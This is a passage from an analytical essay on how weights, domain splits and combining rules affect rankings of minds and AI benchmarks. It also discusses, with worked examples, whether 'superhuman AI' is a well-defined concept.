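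That leaves A and B. They tie when the weight on movement is 8/7 of the weight on calculation, and A ranks first when that ratio is lower.

To express how close this is to the builder's own weights, Foster and colleagues blend those weights with any others at all. The robustness of a ranking is the largest share of outside weights that can never reverse it:

robustness = lead at the builder's weights ÷ (that lead + the rival's largest lead on any one component)

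With weights of 1/3 each, A leads B by 1/3 of a bit, and B's largest lead in any domain is 7 bits, in movement. A's robustness against B is therefore 1/22, or 4.5%. The two tie when movement has 8/22 of the weight and the other two domains have 7/22 each. A's robustness against C is 100%.

### The share of weightings that favour A

Another way to measure robustness is to treat all weightings as equally likely and ask how often A leads. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Whatever language gets, calculation and movement divide the rest, and every division of it is equally likely. A leads when calculation's part of that remainder is more than 7/15. The share of weightings that favour A is therefore

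1 − 7/15 = 8/15, or 53%

Now split movement into two identical parts, walking and grasping, as before. Three domains now divide what language leaves, so each division is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for all the remaining weight on calculation, on walking or on grasping. A still needs calculation to have more than 7/15. The points that satisfy this form a smaller triangle at the calculation corner, with sides 8/15 as long as the original's, so its share of the area is

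(8/15)² = 64/225, or 28%

The minds are the same, but A has gone from slightly more likely than not to lead to clearly unlikely to lead. The principle of indifference causes the same problem with weights as it did with the colours of books. A builder can also use it to make a ranking look robust. If calculation is split into five identical domains and movement stays whole, A leads in 98% of weightings.

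Scales and combining rules move the figure too:

| Version of the score | Share of weightings in which A leads |
|---|---|
| Bits, three domains | 53% |
| Bits, movement split in two | 28% |
| Bits, calculation split in two | 78% |
| Fractions of the best score in each domain | 49% |
| Weighted geometric mean of bits | 48% |
| Percentiles | 33% |

Foster and colleagues' measure handles exact copies better. If walking and grasping share movement's old weight, A's robustness stays at 1/22, because putting all the weight on walking helps B no more than putting it all on movement did. But the measure needs starting weights, and B leads if all four domains start with equal weights. A builder could also draw weights so that near-copies share weight, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose, but A's percentage would then depend on how far apart walking and grasping are.

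### Stating the allowed range

It is safer to state which weights are acceptable and check whether one mind leads under all of them. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) applies this method to the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by health, education and income. The paper's main assumption is that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component.

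The table applies such limits to A and B for three invented users. Language gets whatever weight is left.

| User | Calculation | Movement | A's lead in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 40–60% | 5–20% | 1.8 to 4.45 | A first |
| Warehouse | 10–30% | 40–60% | −3.4 to −0.4 | B first |
| Undecided buyer | 25–40% | 25–40% | −0.8 to 1.45 | Unranked |

A's lead changes linearly with the weights, so its smallest and largest values are always at corners of the allowed range. For the tax office, A's lead is smallest when calculation is weighted at 40% and movement at 20%, which gives 8 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits.

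Splitting movement into walking and grasping doesn't change this table as long as the limits apply to the two together. If the tax office gave each its own range of 5–20%, movement's range would become 10–40%. The limits therefore have to apply to something the user cares about as a whole. If users can't agree on limits, the builder can use the widest range any of them proposes, but this leaves more pairs unranked.

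### Lessons from ranking countries

Development economists have for years tested whether the rankings their indices produce survive other weights. Foster and colleagues applied their measure of this robustness to the 2004 Human Development Index, which weighted its three components equally.

| Pair | Lead on the index | Rival's largest lead on one component | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 100% |
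| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 (income) | 28% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 (health) | 14% |

Australia and Ireland have equal leads, but only Australia's survives every weighting. Iceland's lead is twice as large as Australia's but much less secure. The size of the gap between two totals is therefore a poor guide to whether other weights would reverse their order.

Dominance ordered about 70% of pairs among all 177 countries, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Most of the 70% comes from comparisons that nobody would have disputed, such as a rich, healthy country against a poor one where people die young.

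How finely an index divides its subject also affects how much of the ranking survives other weights. In the 2009 version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth expressed an environmental index of 149 countries with two, six or ten variables. They kept the weights consistent, so every country had the same total in all three versions. The share of country pairs that kept their order under any weighting was 47.4% with two variables, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten.

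These variables measured different things, so a country can lead on ecosystems as a whole and trail on fisheries. Each further division gives the lower-ranked country another chance to be ahead somewhere. In the same way, a list of forty domains will show less dominance among minds than a list of three, even if both describe the same abilities. Anyone who claims that one mind dominates another should therefore say how finely the builder divided the domains.

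The number of robust pairs depends on more than the number of components. The Human Development Index has three components but had more robust pairs than the two-variable environmental index. In the published version of the article, *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) link the prevalence of robust comparisons to the rank correlation between components. If countries that do well on one component usually do well on the others, more pairs will be in the same order on all of them.

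Simulation can test the other choices along with the weights. The OECD's handbook recommends it, and Foster and colleagues describe earlier studies that varied an index's weights, scales, combining rule and list of indicators, and recorded the spread of scores. This can test combinations that a builder might not think to try. But any percentage it produces depends on how often the simulation draws each alternative, just as A's 53% depended on the list of domains.

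### Stability in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have mostly tested the stability of rankings by dropping tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked more than 55 language models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight language tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three.

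Those models are long obsolete, and many were variants of one design that differed in details such as parameter initialisation. Different weights can easily reorder models that are so nearly equal, but they can also easily reorder the few models at the top of a current leaderboard.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the worst reordering they could cause with small-seeming changes, which they made by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on a set of yes-or-no questions. If half the answers become random, they score about 70% and 65%. The gap has halved, which affects the difference between the models' averages exactly as halving the task's weight would, so the test is in effect a search for the most disruptive weights.

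They ran it on seven benchmarks that average their tasks' scores, and allowed a task's influence to fall to about a hundredth of its original level or lower. They also measured each benchmark's diversity on a scale from 0, where all its tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest change in rank, as a share of the maximum |
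|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs whose order reversed. Zhang and Hardt's plot includes artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which would strengthen the correlation if they were included in the calculation. Even when every task kept at least half its influence, 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM could change order, and one of the 100 models could move about 45 places.

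Zhang and Hardt see this sensitivity as a reason to doubt the rankings because they consider the changes that cause it irrelevant. Adding noise to a test is irrelevant to which model does better on it, but the equivalent change of weights matters a lot to someone who cares more about mathematics than about common sense. A benchmark that covers different abilities should give different rankings to people who value those abilities differently.

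High stability isn't good in itself either. Zhang and Hardt's most stable benchmark consists of one task copied 100 times. A builder could make A's lead over B just as stable by testing only calculation.

Rankings that count wins instead of averaging scores can also be unstable. Zhang and Hardt took eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another, and tried to reorder the top fifth by adding weaker models. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one of the top models by at least half the number of places in the top fifth.

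### Reporting what survives

Of the three minds, C ranks third, and A ranks above B unless movement gets more than 8/7 the weight of calculation. This is a partial ordering, and giving the tie point of 8/7 lets readers apply their own weights. The report should also state that the tie point assumes scores measured in bits and combined as a weighted sum.

Foster and colleagues prove that partial orderings of this kind can be coherent even when the person making them can't name exact weights. Suppose someone leaves some pairs unranked, but the comparisons they do make are consistent with one another, respect dominance, don't change if both options are mixed in the same proportion with a third, and don't jump when scores change slightly. That person is then comparing options as if they had a set of acceptable weights and ranked one option above another only when it scores higher under all of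 them.

With more than a few minds, a range of possible ranks for each mind is easier to read than a list of pairs. The builder has to find this range from whole rankings, because pairwise results can make it look too wide. Suppose three minds score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 in two domains. The third mind can only rank second or third, even though neither of the others dominates it. If the weights add up to 1, one of the others always has a total of at least 5, while the third mind always has 4.

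The range should also include other combining rules, since the place of humans on GLUE depended heavily on which rule Rofin and colleagues applied.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Two indexes ranked two leading models of September 2026 differently. Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra first, while Artificial Analysis had Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Results on single tests show why the totals could disagree.

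| Test | Who reported the result | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra |
| Office automation | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert-level academic questions) | OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1 |

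The first four rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison because one outside company reported them all. These four rows alone show that neither model leads on every test. The last row comes from OpenAI's own table, so the testing conditions warrant caution, though a company has little motive to exaggerate a rival's lead.

Leading on three tests to Astra's two doesn't put Fable ahead overall, because counting leads gives every test equal weight and ignores the size of each lead. The tie at 53 is more informative because scores that round to the same whole number differ by less than a point. Foster and colleagues' measure would therefore be close to zero unless the gaps on single tests were also tiny. The two should stay unranked unless a buyer's purpose favours one kind of test.

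GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. But this result depends on how the abilities are divided. Both models have 4 points out of 10 for retrieving long-term memories and 3 for speed, and if either ability were split into its parts, GPT-4 might score higher on one of them.

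## Whether "superhuman AI" is well defined

GPT-5 outranks GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities, however the abilities are weighted. Critics of the term "superhuman AI" doubt that any machine will ever outrank people in this way. Some go further and argue that the term is meaningless because intelligence is not one quantity.

### The case against the term

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports ranking them from least to most intelligent. He notes that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

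Kelly also argues from engineering that a design can't be the best at everything, because improving one feature means giving up something elsewhere. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do physically. He expects the same to be true of thinking machines.

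In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote equations in which intelligence is a single number that grows over time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this in his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He expects that Bostrom would call it a simplification, but he thinks Bostrom's argument depends on it, particularly the conclusion that machines will pass quickly from human intelligence to something far greater. Memory size and processing speed are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

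Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument about weights explicit. They hold that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They use the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that no system can be good at everything, and add that a system with limited resources does better by specialising. For example, they think different AI systems should handle protein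 folding and laundry.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, found those theorems less interesting. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he points out that they rule out only a mind that does well in all environments, when doing well in almost all of them would be enough. He then asks whether a stronger theorem might be true, one showing that it is very hard to do well even across many domains.

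His example has three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and a mind's power is the product of its scores. Suppose these three minds are equally hard to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores penalises an uneven profile, but the specialist is still the most powerful. Armstrong also supposes that minds of different types combine badly. Putting a social specialist and a spatial specialist into one brain would then yield scores of only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than that of either specialist alone. He presents this as a possibility that deserves attention, and remains convinced that general intelligence can be built. If the stronger theorem were true, broadly superhuman AI would be hard to make, but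 the phrase would still be meaningful.

### From many dimensions to no comparison

Kelly's argument, with the step about weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel supply, runs as follows:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. No set of weights for these dimensions is uniquely correct.
3. Therefore no comparison of overall intelligence has a definite answer.
4. Therefore "superhuman AI" has no definite meaning.

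The first two claims are well supported, but the third doesn't follow from them. Mind C ranks below minds A and B under every set of positive weights. If Model X and Model Y are two such sets, they will give C different scores but both rank it last. A comparison has a definite answer as long as every reasonable model gives the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make such a comparison themselves when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

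*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that Legg and Hutter's weights rely on the assumption that performance in different environments can be compared and added up. Ranking C below A doesn't require this assumption, because it compares calculation only with calculation and movement only with movement.

The second claim does imply that some comparisons, such as the one between A and B, have no definite answer. This is probably true of most current comparisons between AI systems and people. But Kelly needs the conclusion to hold for every machine anyone could build.

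*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published on 1 April, applies the same reasoning to size. It claims to prove that no machine can be larger than a person, though it concedes that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow dimensions". One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such measures, the argument goes, any machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others.

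The joke works because a jumbo jet exceeds a person in height, girth and weight. There may be infinitely many ways to combine these three quantities, but an object that is ahead on all three is ahead on every combination that rises whenever any of them rises. The number of possible measures therefore doesn't matter when they all depend on the same few quantities in this way and one object is ahead on all of them. Size also has cases like A and B. A long rope is longer than a person but weighs less, so there is no useful answer to which is larger.

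A critic could reply that everybody knows the dimensions of size, whereas nobody has a complete list for intelligence. The same difficulty affects *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten says every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because they are far ahead of him in each skill. One mind could likewise be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. A reader answered that people know the component skills of center field and can measure them fairly objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence.

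An unlisted ability might turn out to be an exception, which limits how confidently anyone can claim that one mind dominates another, but the claim still has meaning. Felten also points out that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly is right about all his main claims, because a machine needs only to outperform people, not to think as they do or have unlimited intelligence.

### Humans and chimpanzees

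Yudkowsky and Soares concede to Davis that intelligence isn't a single number, but point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Their example is persuasive, but it differs from Felten's because people don't beat chimpanzees at everything. A commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* suggests that a chimpanzee would be better than even an athletic person at working out a route through the treetops and deciding which branches to avoid.

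An invented example shows why the exception matters so little. Suppose a person leads a chimpanzee by 10 bits in each of nineteen domains, and the chimpanzee leads by 2 bits in the twentieth, finding routes through trees. The chimpanzee has the higher total only if that one domain gets more than five-sixths of the weight. Someone interested mainly in finding routes through trees might accept such weights, but hardly anyone comparing the two minds in general would. The human lead holds under a very wide range of weights, though not all.

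AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* also concedes that chimpanzees are better at some things, but argues that at some point this stops mattering. People irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. This argument is about power rather than intelligence, and power may be the better subject for someone worried about extinction. But the argument also requires that greater intelligence bring correspondingly greater power, a premise Davis questioned.

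### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom calls a mind superintelligent if its cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Like Good's definition, this one needs a list of domains but no weights. Whether a mind qualifies can depend on how finely the list divides the domains.

Suppose someone compares a machine with a person at three tasks and also averages them into one domain, movement.

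| | Walking | Grasping boxes | Grasping glassware | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's lead in bits | 6 | 2 | −1 | 2.33 |

The machine is ahead if the list has one entry for movement, but if the list has three, it is ahead in all but glassware. If it led by 1 bit in glassware instead, it would lead in movement under any weights, because a weighted average of 6, 2 and 1 can't be less than 1. A machine that leads in every narrow domain therefore also leads in any broader domain made by averaging them, but it can lead in the broader domain without leading in every part. So a claim that a machine exceeds people in every domain is more informative if the list is finely divided.

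"Virtually all" creates another difficulty because it can lead people to count domains. Suppose a machine is ahead in 19 of 20 domains, or 95%, and behind only in handling fragile objects. If that domain is split into ten, for glassware, eggs and so on, and the machine is behind in each, it leads in 19 of 29, or 66%. If each of the other nineteen is split into ten instead, and the machine leads in all the parts, it leads in 190 of 191, or more than 99%. A share of domains is a composite score with equal weights, so it fails the splitting test.

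*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the phrase into a formula. It sorts tasks into families and calculates a margin for each:

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √number of tasks)

A family counts toward the AI's coverage if the margin reaches a threshold such as 2. Coverage is the share of families that count, and superintelligence requires the margin to reach the threshold in every family.

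But the margin measures how certain it is that the AI leads, so it grows with the number of tasks even if the size of the lead stays the same. Suppose the AI leads by 1 point on average in each of two families of 200 tasks, and the differences in each family have a standard deviation of 10. Each margin is 1.41, so neither family counts and coverage is zero. Merging them into one family of 400 tasks raises the margin to 2 and coverage to 100%. Few people would say that an AI with a one-point lead "greatly exceeds" human performance.

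Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), avoids counting domains by requiring a superintelligence to beat all humans by a significant margin, or perform optimally, in *all* cognitive domains. The exception for optimal play covers games like tic-tac-toe, where a careful person can always get a draw. But one narrow domain in which people do better is enough to disqualify a machine, so how domains are divided matters even more than it does under Bostrom's definition.

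### Which humans

The word "human" also needs defining. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. That is a good reason for a definition to specify a reference point, as recent definitions do.

In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), whether an AI outperforms humans can depend on whether it is compared with individuals or with a team. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. An AI that scores 3 for both skills would have a competence of 3, which is higher than any individual's, although it codes worse than the coders and writes worse than the writers. But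 a coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 5, which is higher than the AI's.

Imas and colleagues reserve "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that exceeds every human at tasks and at coordinating with others, and that keeps producing more per worker as its organisation grows. This definition needs no total score. It also works for teams, because a team's average in a skill can't be higher than its best member's score. If an AI scores 9.5 in both coding and writing, and no human scores as high in either, it therefore beats the average of any team of coders and writers in each skill.

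*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must be at least ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could in principle match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

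Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this definition partly because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might still improve the system's performance until it is far beyond the level the definition is meant to capture. Garfinkel and colleagues' parody includes a cruder version of the same idea, that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a person together.

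### Ill-defined or merely unlikely

Several of the critics' arguments support a prediction rather than the claim that the term is meaningless. Kelly says that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if we know what outperforming people at everything would mean, and a machine that did so would be superhuman by one reasonable definition.

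Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from machines. In an exchange reported in AGI Friday, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks that even very skilled AI systems will do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. He doesn't find this reassuring, and expects AI that threatens human survival to look stranger than most people imagine.

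Trade-offs only weakly support the prediction. A protein specialist may always beat a generalist of the same size at folding proteins, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue. But a superhuman generalist only has to beat people, who must also spread limited resources over many tasks. Armstrong answers his own worry by suggesting that builders might network specialists together, though he doubts that very different minds would be easy to connect.

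Current failures are also weak evidence against a single scale. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could program and speak dozens of languages, wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter then reported that OpenAI's o3 got the length right when given the same task. The post's author replied that the particular failure was never the point. On this view, a single scale is misleading because a system can match experts at one task and be useless at another. That argument holds as long as such gaps last. Another commenter expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, in which case a single line would fairly summarize the trend.

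### Thresholds without a total

One alternative to a score is an open contest, in which people and machines attempt the same problem by any method they like. The result determines how much planning counts relative to calculation, so nobody has to choose weights. This works well for a single problem, but Genewein and colleagues' contest covers "virtually all" tasks, so someone would again have to decide how to count them. Nobody could assemble the experts needed to run it, either. Contests can also produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a machine might beat one group of people and lose to another, with no clear winner.

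Naming particular dangerous capabilities avoids most of this problem. Bostrom lists several, including hacking, social manipulation, strategy and technology research. He was also sceptical of total scores, and wrote that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, since it might just be very good at IQ questions. AGI Friday says that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the writer Holden Karnofsky also prefer to discuss concrete capabilities.

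Testing a machine against a list of capabilities can identify one that is dangerous in a single domain and poor in the rest. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that ability in one domain could be enough to make a machine dangerous. Someone replied that a narrow system has only one approach to try, while a general one can search through many. Testing each capability separately could therefore miss a system that is moderately good at several and combines them. Even a single item on the list, such as "hacking", covers many skills, so a threshold for it needs its own definition.

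Another candidate is the share of human work that AI does. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that testing this would require an ever-growing set of tasks. "Most" also has to be measured in hours, wages or jobs, so the share is itself a weighted total, though one with a practical meaning. The share also depends on more than ability. In Imas and colleagues' model, it depends on the cost of running the AI, and teams of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. AI could therefore be more capable than most individuals and still do little of the work.

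Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks. If one system masters chess in an hour and laundry in a month, and another does the reverse, ranking them still requires weighting the tasks. Their definition also requires that a system be able to learn to exceed people at *any* task people can do. This is at least as demanding as Bostrom's "virtually all", except that the system may learn first. For tasks people can't do, they require "utility", which they don't define.

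### Claims that need a single scale

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI's intelligence doubles every year | One scale with a true zero |
| The step from mouse to man is bigger than the step from an ordinary person to Einstein | One scale on which gaps are comparable |
| AI will reach human level in a given year | Weights, or some other rule for ranking unlike minds |
| An AI exceeds every person in each listed domain | The list, and a measure within each domain |
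| An AI can break into a certain kind of network unaided | A definition of the task |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds have a linear order. Even with such an order, whether growth is exponential depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a mind gains one bit of optimization power a year in some domain. Its progress is linear when measured in bits, but exponential when measured by the size of the target it can hit, which halves with each bit. Kelly says there is no evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's answer that exponential increases in computation and complexity add "levels" of ability one at a time. Whether this is slow or fast growth depends on how much ability each level adds, which neither Kelly nor Kurzweil says.

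Growth in the inputs to AI is easier to state. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives about 11 times as much effective computing power each year, which they round down to ten. This estimate has a unit, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the resulting systems will be.

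An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, requires less than Davis supposed. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) notes that Bostrom called his equations illustrations and said one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead. MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version, in which systems with greater programming ability create systems with still greater programming ability, and other reasoning abilities rise too. This replaces general intelligence with a narrower quantity, though MIRI allows that programming may itself consist of several abilities. The argument then depends on a correlation between programming and other abilities, and MIRI leaves open whether those would keep up or lag far behind. Forecasting the speed of the process still requires measuring something, such as the time each improvement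 takes.

The forecast date for "human-level AI" depends on how the domains are weighted. In an invented forecast, mind B, with 4 bits in calculation, 6 in language and 10 in movement, represents a person. A machine starts with 12, 3 and 2 bits in these domains and gains 0.2, 0.5 and 1 bit a year. With equal weights, its total passes the person's after 1.8 years. If movement counts double, this takes 4.1 years. The machine is ahead in calculation from the start but overtakes the person in language only after six years and in movement after eight, so it never has a human profile. With any set of positive weights, its total is ahead of the person's by year eight. Forecasters who disagree about the weights can still agree that the machine will be ahead in all three domains after year eight.
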